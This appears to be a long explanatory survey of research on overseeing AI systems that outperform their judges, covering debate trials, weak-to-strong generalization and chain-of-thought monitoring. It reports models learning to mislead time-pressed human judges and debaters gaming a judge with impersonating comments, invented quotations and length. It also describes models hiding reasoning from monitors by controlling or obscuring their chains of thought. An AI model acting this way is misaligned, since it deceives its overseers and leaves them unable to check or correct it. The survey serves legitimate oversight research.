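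People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to know which of his patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. A model that learns from raters who miss certain errors can likewise receive feedback that reinforces those errors.

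The conditions may be too strict for machines in one respect. A review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, compared human judgement with formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63, people did better in eight, and there was no real difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein explain that algorithms can find weak cues and apply them consistently, and so can have some skill where human intuition has almost none. The algorithms' accuracy in such settings is still limited.

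Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms in case conditions change, although they note that operators become less watchful once an algorithm is in charge. Someone also has to know how the system learned. For example, a hospital can't apply the second row of the table if the developer won't say whether the training labels came from biopsies or doctors' opinions.

### One honest adviser and two liars

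In 2023, members of an online forum invented a game called Deception Chess to find out whether people could use expert advice when some of the experts were lying. They wanted to imitate the situation of a person who needs help from AI systems but doesn't know which to trust. Three stronger players advised a weak player in a game against a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make the weak player lose.

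The player won the first game without knowing which adviser to trust. Afterwards he assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being honest. Late in the game, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone else found the sacrifice suspicious, so the player refused it and won another way.

Several things made the game easier than it should have been. The liars mostly gave good advice in the first half to earn trust. At one point a liar called the honest adviser's suggestion a plot, and the liar's own move turned out to be better. The computer also made some simple mistakes.

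In the second game, the player was new to chess and the gap in skill was much larger. He misunderstood the notation several times and didn't realise that there were two liars. On move 22, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was later checkmated. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying, and he identified the other liar once he knew there was a second.

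The first player won while trusting the wrong adviser, and the second lost although he could identify both liars by the end, so the result of a game is a poor measure of how well someone judged the advice. The organiser ran only these two informal games, which prove little in any case.

*AI debate* describes a variation in which a chess player wrote the arguments for two pretend AI systems. One volunteer, who estimated his strength at about 1450 on a popular chess site, questioned both at length. He thought there was a 75% chance that the deceptive one was honest and chose its move, a blunder that turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of the same size. He said he couldn't check lines of play longer than about three moves.

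In an earlier position, all three people who chose between the two suggestions picked the weaker move. One of them, who had a US rating of 2100, dismissed part of the honest side's argument as "total nonsense", although its writer had given his genuine thoughts. The test was hard because the two moves were close in strength.

Later trials have been larger, but most used AI debaters on tasks other than chess. In one, by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate. These trials don't settle what happens over a whole chess game, where a liar can give good advice for 20 moves and then succeed with one bad move.

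### How institutions supervise experts

Courts, hospitals and governments already supervise experts whose reasoning outsiders can't follow. They ask for written records and second opinions, and they hold people liable for harm. One could argue that the same measures would be enough for AI systems.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces how non-experts have overseen government agencies under US law since 1887. The law makes clear who is responsible for a decision, requires agencies to give reasons on a written record, and forces them to disclose what reviewers need. Judges then mostly check the procedure. When they examine the substance, they often ask whether the decision is plausible, which is easier than asking whether it is right. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens admitted in deliberations over a technical case about air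 pollution.

The procedures also take a lot of time and work. Caputo cites a recent change to a single number, the limit for fine particles in the air, which took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

A written record is useful even if its reasons aren't the official's real ones, as long as someone can challenge them. Companies and campaign groups that dislike a decision hire their own experts to look for mistakes. If an agency relied on a non-human strategy, the only outside expert able to do this might be another AI system.

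Courts face a similar difficulty with expert witnesses. Goldman describes how, from 1923 to 1993, an expert's method had to be generally accepted in its field. Since then, general acceptance has been one of four criteria, which also include peer review. Both tests let a judge rely on a community of people who know the method. No such community exists for an AI strategy that no person uses, though the strategy could still have a good record of results.

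A second medical opinion is useful only if the second doctor might notice what the first one missed. Similarly, asking another copy of the same model is easy, but it may repeat the error.

Liability depends on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to a mistake, which is hard if a system makes slightly worse decisions about thousands of patients and no single case looks wrong. It also depends on somebody having something to lose. A model can't pay damages, so its developer or user has to, which gives them a reason to test it. But if a court judges negligence by what a competent doctor would have done, it will struggle to judge a diagnosis that no doctor could have reached.

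Caputo doesn't think existing procedures are enough for AI in government. He proposes a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a rule for when an update requires new procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, without having to follow the reasoning behind each decision. The rule about updates addresses a weakness of track records, but the audits still need tests with known answers.

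Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that critical human peer review of AI agents could become obsolete. They want agents to earn trust by demonstrating competence and making claims that others can test. If other AI systems did that testing, an audit would be less useful the more errors the auditor shared with the system it examined.

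## Experiments in which people judge stronger AI systems

Researchers have also asked people to judge the work of AI systems and counted the judges' mistakes. The researchers need questions whose answers they already know, and they have to put the judges at a disadvantage, usually by hiding information, limiting the time or choosing subjects the judges haven't studied.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

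*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training from human feedback improves answers or only makes them look better. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program that had to pass several tests, 34 on average.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to the reading questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after training and didn't know which were which.

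| Task and source of the reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, a scorer trained on this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, a scorer trained on chatbot users' preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

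Training rarely made the models more accurate. In the first row, judges did worse than chance. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Programs written by the trained models were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the source of these persuasive errors in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their length, leaving the model too little text to work out the answer to about 87% of the reading questions. The scorer never saw the passages, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. After training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98%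 of the time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the second set-up in the table with a newer model and gave both the model and the scorer the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or the part with human judges.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had withheld the passage from the scorer on purpose, because people short of time can't check long documents either. They also said that many developers cut long texts too.

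The human results still show that people accept many wrong answers under time pressure. The judges had three minutes, and reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 at an ordinary pace. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training leads models to give such answers. It shows what can happen when a model can't find the truth and its judge can't recognise it. A person judging an argument built on alien concepts would be in much the same position as the scorer without the passage, and could reward only how the argument sounds.

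### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Early debate trials hid the evidence from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters can quote from the story, and software verifies the quotations. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

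Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with both human and AI debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, with people and weaker models as judges. Also in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind added tasks such as maths and coding, in which the judge saw the same information as the debaters and their greater ability was the judge's only disadvantage.

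| Trial | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | What the judge gained |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 84% right with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The story | 78% with debate, 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 88% with debate, 60% without help |
| Kenton's 2024 trial, hidden story | The story | Weaker AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy |
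| Kenton's 2024 trial, nothing hidden | Greater ability | Little or nothing compared with answering alone |

The AI debaters of 2023 debated poorly. They quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. The AI consultants were also less convincing than human consultants when arguing for wrong answers, which helps explain why judges did better with the AI consultants.

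Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive, whereas Wen's judges, who heard only one side, became less accurate.

Most of the gain in these trials seems to come from finding evidence. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. A judge who sees the right sentence from the story can understand it immediately, but a debater whose reasons are alien to the judge has no such sentence to quote.

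Even successful debates left judges too confident. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues hid nothing from the judge and used a far stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. It collected 507 judgements from people across five experiments. The questions covered ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and 3D-printed organs.

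One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. One debater pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban.

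Each judge chose a statement, read three rounds of debate with up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. In the consultancy version, the judge could ask the consultant questions.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58%, then 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57%, then 73% |

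Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but almost equally in both directions. This would happen if people tended to believe whichever consultant they got. Consultancy also made people more confident than debate did, without making them more accurate.

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but it comes from 23 people who changed their minds. The debate group also started out less accurate than chance, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues had chosen false statements that were plausible, and nearly half of the debate group started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Among these people, the share who were right rose from 20% before the debate to 44% afterwards. Among people whose general belief was correct, it rose from 62% to 70%.

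An accuracy of 57.6%, or 53 right verdicts out of 92, is far from reliable. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. So the trial shows that debate moved people towards the truth, but it can't rule out that they ended up no better than chance. If a developer used such judges to train a model, about 42 of every 100 verdicts would reward the wrong side.

Carro and colleagues tried two ways to get better results from weak judges. The first was to use only confident verdicts. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or higher. But only 28% of verdicts met that bar, so the other 72% would need another judge.

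The second is to combine several judges. The researchers took existing answers from people who had read the same debate and grouped them into 72 panels of three, whose members had never met. Majority voting was right 62.5% of the time after the debate. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. In another experiment, people discussed the question after a debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

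If judges made independent mistakes and each was right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote of about 115 judges would be right 95% of the time. But judges often share a misconception, which makes larger panels less helpful. When most members of a panel began with the wrong general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other panels.

People may do better on subjects they know more about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed claims about the disease and were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

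### AI models as the weaker judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker models to do most of the judging. The results for them were mixed. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same debates, here without telling them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
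| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts from their training data, so they could learn little from a debate and might be talked out of a right answer. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. But this doesn't fit the human judges well, since they improved even though they were presumably further behind than most of the models.

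In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right (26% of the time) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, these figures were 19% and 26%, so discussion tended to favour the right answer. The difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance with three judges, but it was clearer with seven.

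Elasky and colleagues found that one critique worked about as well as a full debate. Leaving out the later rounds, in which each side answers the other, made no measurable difference to the judge. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added maths problems and reported that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

### Training by debate, and debaters that exploit the judge

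Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, but most trials only tested models that were already trained. This matters because training rewards whatever wins, including tricks that fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early attempt to train a model by having it debate against itself, and the judge became more accurate.

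In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

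In the baseline, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which may be more useful than the extra two points. When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower learning, though, because the debate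 runs changed the model a quarter as much at each step and spent only half of the training on solutions.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that debate training without such limits leads to exploitation of the judge by default. The limits also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution.

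Instructions had little effect on what the players learned. The critic became just as hostile when its prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and a solver instructed to give wrong answers still learned to solve the problems.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A system may therefore be able to identify a wrong answer but unable to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong, even in school-style maths, where both use the same concepts.

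Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment from the same year, in which Wells and colleagues saw accuracy and exploitation rise together. The model got better at easier maths problems, while the critic learned to sway the judge by condemning solutions in harsh language, whether they were right or wrong. So solutions can improve while verdicts get worse. A developer who wants only better solutions might accept that, but a supervisor deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the verdict to be right.

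### What happens as the gap in ability grows

A method that works for a slightly stronger system may fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with language models of different strengths in four games, each of which has an overseer and an opponent:

- In debate, a judge has to pick the right side.
- In Mafia, a group has to work out which of its members is secretly eliminating the others.
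- In a code game, an auditor has to spot a hidden flaw that the opponent has planted in a program.
- In a war game, a monitor has to stop an AI system from escaping.

The study measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings from a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. In an ordinary contest, a player rated 400 points lower should win about 9% of the time. Using trends fitted to the games, the study estimated that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the war game. These rates fall further as the gap grows.

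Debate's result of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two sides, though it looks far better than the other results. The trends were more encouraging in most of the debate tests, where stronger judges did better and stronger debaters did not get better at fooling them. In the code game, however, the opponent gained more from extra ability than the auditor did.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If five stages each have an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%.

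No people took part as overseers, and users' votes are a rough measure of ability. The figures can't be used to predict how well human judges would do, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from trials in which the gap in ability was small.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

If judges can't follow a strong model's solutions, developers could train the model to write ones they can follow. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with grade-school maths problems, using what they call a prover-verifier game:

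1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model in a "helpful" role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The same kind of model in a "sneaky" role earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to check, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. People with limited time grew more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

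Training only for correct answers raised accuracy the most but made solutions harder for people to check. Training for legibility raised accuracy only about half as much.

For arithmetic word problems, the model loses some performance in exchange for a clearer version of a solution that people could have found themselves. The loss could be much larger where the best method is a non-human strategy. The model might have to give up the method that makes it better than people, or write a readable solution that has little to do with how it found the answer, as Claude did when it explained its addition. Elasky and colleagues note that these games optimise for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. The verifier also learns from problems with known answers, which a supervisor may not have.

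### Learning more than the labels teach

In another approach, called weak-to-strong generalization, researchers expect the judge to make mistakes and hope the stronger model will not copy them. A weak supervisor labels examples, and a strong model trains on the labels. The strong model may then outperform its supervisor because it already has the relevant knowledge and only needs to be shown which task to do.

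Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in 2023, with small models in place of human supervisors. They measured how much of the gap in performance the strong model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A supervisor might be right 60% of the time, and a strong model might be right 75% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% of the time when trained on correct labels. In that case, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

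On language tasks, strong models consistently outperformed their weaker supervisors. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This required an extra term in the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they differed from the labels.

The experiments also included chess puzzles, in which a model has to name the best first move. Strong models trained by the weakest supervisors recovered a share of the gap near zero, but the share could exceed 40% when the two models were close in strength. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Training a series of models, each slightly stronger than its teacher, helped.

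The chess result is discouraging for oversight of non-human strategies. The human text used to train a language model probably contains many examples of the concepts behind most language tasks, so even poor labels may be enough to teach the model which concepts to use. A weak chess player's labels are wrong in the positions where strong play is hardest to see, so they may teach the model to play weakly instead. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

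Like the reporter in the diamond example, a strong model trained on human labels could learn to predict what people will say, including their errors. This may be easier for a model trained on human text than copying a small model's errors was for GPT-4. If so, the experiment's results are too optimistic. Checking whether the method has worked on a hard question also still requires knowing the right answer.

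### What the trials have not asked

In nearly all of these trials, people already knew the answers, and the arguments used ideas that people share.

| Trial | What settles the question | What the arguments consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The text of a story | Quotations |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Published sources | Facts about science and technology |
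| Rahman and colleagues | Reliable sources on COVID-19 | Ordinary claims and evidence |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Answers to competition problems | Mathematical steps |
| Elasky and colleagues | Test cases and hidden solutions | Counterexamples and flaws in the reasoning |

An exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used subjective questions with no accepted answer and so couldn't measure whether the judges were right.

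Burns and colleagues used puzzles from chess, where machines use non-human strategies, but no person judged the moves and no model argued for them. In the AlphaZero study, grandmasters studied example moves that illustrated non-human ideas, but they heard no arguments. In Deception Chess, people had to choose between rival advisers, but these were human rather than AI systems.

The trials described here leave a gap, because none meets all three of these conditions: the researchers can establish the correct answer independently, the system reaches that answer by a non-human strategy, and a human judge has to decide based on arguments that reflect this strategy, with a second system arguing against it.

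Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is specialised, not because the reasoning is complex. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing superhuman systems may face different kinds of failure.

The existing results therefore measure how well people cope with missing facts, too little time or less skill, but not with missing concepts. A judge who lacks the concepts may do worse than 57.6%, because they can't follow even a true and relevant argument. They may also do better, if a good opponent finds a prediction that both sides understand and disagree about, which the judge can test without following either side's reasons.

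## Systems in use: reading what models write while they reason

Most leading language models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read that text, flag anything suspicious and block the action or refer it to a person. According to Pachocki, this kind of monitoring has been OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave in situations unlike their training.

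### Why long reasoning had to pass through words

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, made the case for this method. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most harmful things an AI system could do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require a lot of planning, with many steps that depend on each other.
2. A transformer can't do a long series of such steps in one forward pass, so it has to use its chain of thought as working memory.
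3. Language models learn from human text, so they normally use words in their reasoning much as people do.
4. Developers can reward a model for its final result alone. The chain of thought then has no direct incentive to look good, and may contain plans that training would penalise in an answer.

Step 1 is a judgement. Korbak and colleagues accept that some harmful actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. Step 2 follows from the design of a transformer. Step 3 is an observation about existing models, and the design doesn't prevent a model from giving words meanings that people can't decode.

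Models often write out their reasoning even when a task is easy enough to do without it. This has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, since models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a training task. But on an easy task, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have reasoned about misbehaving without writing it down.

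The argument never covered what happens within a forward pass. The computation that leads a model to write one word rather than another does not appear in the text. If a model writes that a shadow on a chest scan has an irregular edge and is therefore probably malignant, a reader can follow the step from the edge to the diagnosis. But the word "irregular" may summarize thousands of cues, or other cues may have determined the diagnosis before the model wrote anything. Similarly, when Claude explained its addition by describing carrying the 1, it left out how it had really added.

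### Why OpenAI can rely on it less

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model card "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the chain of thought, according to The Stack. OpenAI tests this with three monitors. One gets only the chain of thought, one gets only the model's actions, and one gets both. The monitor that got both did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

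Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline:

- Models increasingly reason while they communicate with people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it's harder to keep the reasoning out of training.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the initial training in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

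Step 4 of the argument is weaker because reasoning and communication mix. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train that text. But training on outputs alone may still change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a countermeasure for each.

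OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

### What models can do without writing anything

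Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by telling a model to answer problems immediately. They rate each problem by how long people take to solve it. The model's time horizon is how long people take on problems that the model solves half of the time.

The AI Security Institute published new measurements in December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached 6 minutes at most. In September the Institute had estimated 30 minutes for Astra, and warned that the figure might be too high if some of the problems had leaked into the model's training data.

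*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure using 37 benchmarks in maths, puzzles, programming and other subjects. It puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate depends on an assumption, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard problems. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. For tasks with short answers, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. The assumption is plausible, but a different number of imaginary benchmarks would give a different result. Astra is also much less reliable than the headline figure makes it look. Under the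 same assumption, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about a minute and a half.

The gains were uneven, as these scores without written reasoning show:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
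| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Much of the gain in Astra's time horizon probably comes from doing more in parallel or from better shortcuts, since Pachocki has put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A 40-minute time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model silently works through 40 minutes of human steps. Astra's perfect score on chained look-ups shows that it can also do several dependent steps without writing them out. But it failed most of the Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which often require a person to try a number, follow the consequences and go back.

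OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture helped as well. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought.

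If this is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because pretraining works by lowering perplexity. Lower perplexity makes a model more useful, but it would also let the model do more of its work where a monitor can't read it.

### Control over the written text

A chain of thought is less informative if the model can choose what appears in it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results from a test of 13 models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks came with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to write it all in lowercase. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often mentioned that they were failing to comply, but they kept failing. Control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful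 results. In one small open model, control fell more than tenfold during that stage.

Six months later, the results were different. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from Astra's system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In the Institute's tests, recent models also evaded monitors more often than earlier ones.

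People disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. An OpenAI researcher attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct training on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for that explanation because it goes well beyond the earlier trend. The March results had suggested that reinforcement learning reduces control, but OpenAI's November study found that it can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. Such an increase may explain part of the change in Astra.

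Some of the original argument still holds. Models still have difficulty controlling their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI also asked Astra to solve an extra maths problem without being noticed. When the problem was hard enough to need written reasoning, a monitor that had access to everything and was looking for unrelated maths always detected it. This supports step 2, but maths leaves recognisable traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that someone plotting a revolution can use notes that look harmless, such as a list of train times.

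### Text that drifts from ordinary English

Training that rewards a model only for its results also does nothing to keep its writing clear. Korbak and colleagues cite research from 2020 and 2022 suggesting that language models trained this way can drift from readable English.

Similar things have since appeared in reasoning models. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which used words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions" in ways that made little sense in ordinary English. That year Arun Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Apart from Claude, the reasoning models wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave readable answers. Their reasoning got harder to read on harder questions.

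It's unclear whether the illegible passages help models reach their answers. When Jose had a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the rest was useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not correlate with accuracy.

Text can also help a model without meaning anything. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question and still told Astra to answer immediately. Its score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points, probably because each extra token gives the network another place to calculate in parallel. On one other benchmark, though, adding a few numbers lowered the score.

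If strange passages in a chain of thought work like these numbers, a monitor would see that the model was calculating something but not what, and translating the passages wouldn't help much. If the passages are a private shorthand, a patient researcher might be able to decode them. If they are just leftovers from training, a monitor can ignore them. Existing experiments don't distinguish these possibilities well.

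### Reasoning in internal vectors

In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors (lists of numbers from inside the network) to the next step instead of putting its intermediate results into words. This keeps information that writing would discard. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 16-bit values takes up 80,000 bits. The extra capacity attracts developers, but a monitor can no longer read the intermediate steps.

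Leading systems seem to have moved only slightly toward reasoning outside of text. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra loops some of its layers, but only to a small extent, and that OpenAI says this did little to reduce monitorability. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and replacing that text entirely would be a much bigger change.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its May 2026 report, still described such systems as a future possibility. The report drew on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether latent reasoning would become dominant, and listed more than 20 ways current oversight could degrade. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in December that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

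### Catching bad intent without the mechanism

One reply is that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of how a model works. A bank investigating an employee for fraud can learn a lot from an email that mentions the plan, even if the email doesn't explain the accounting.

There is good evidence that even a partial record of a model's reasoning helps monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested whether monitors could catch AI agents doing a hidden side task. Letting monitors read GPT-5's reasoning raised the share they caught by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often from its actions alone.

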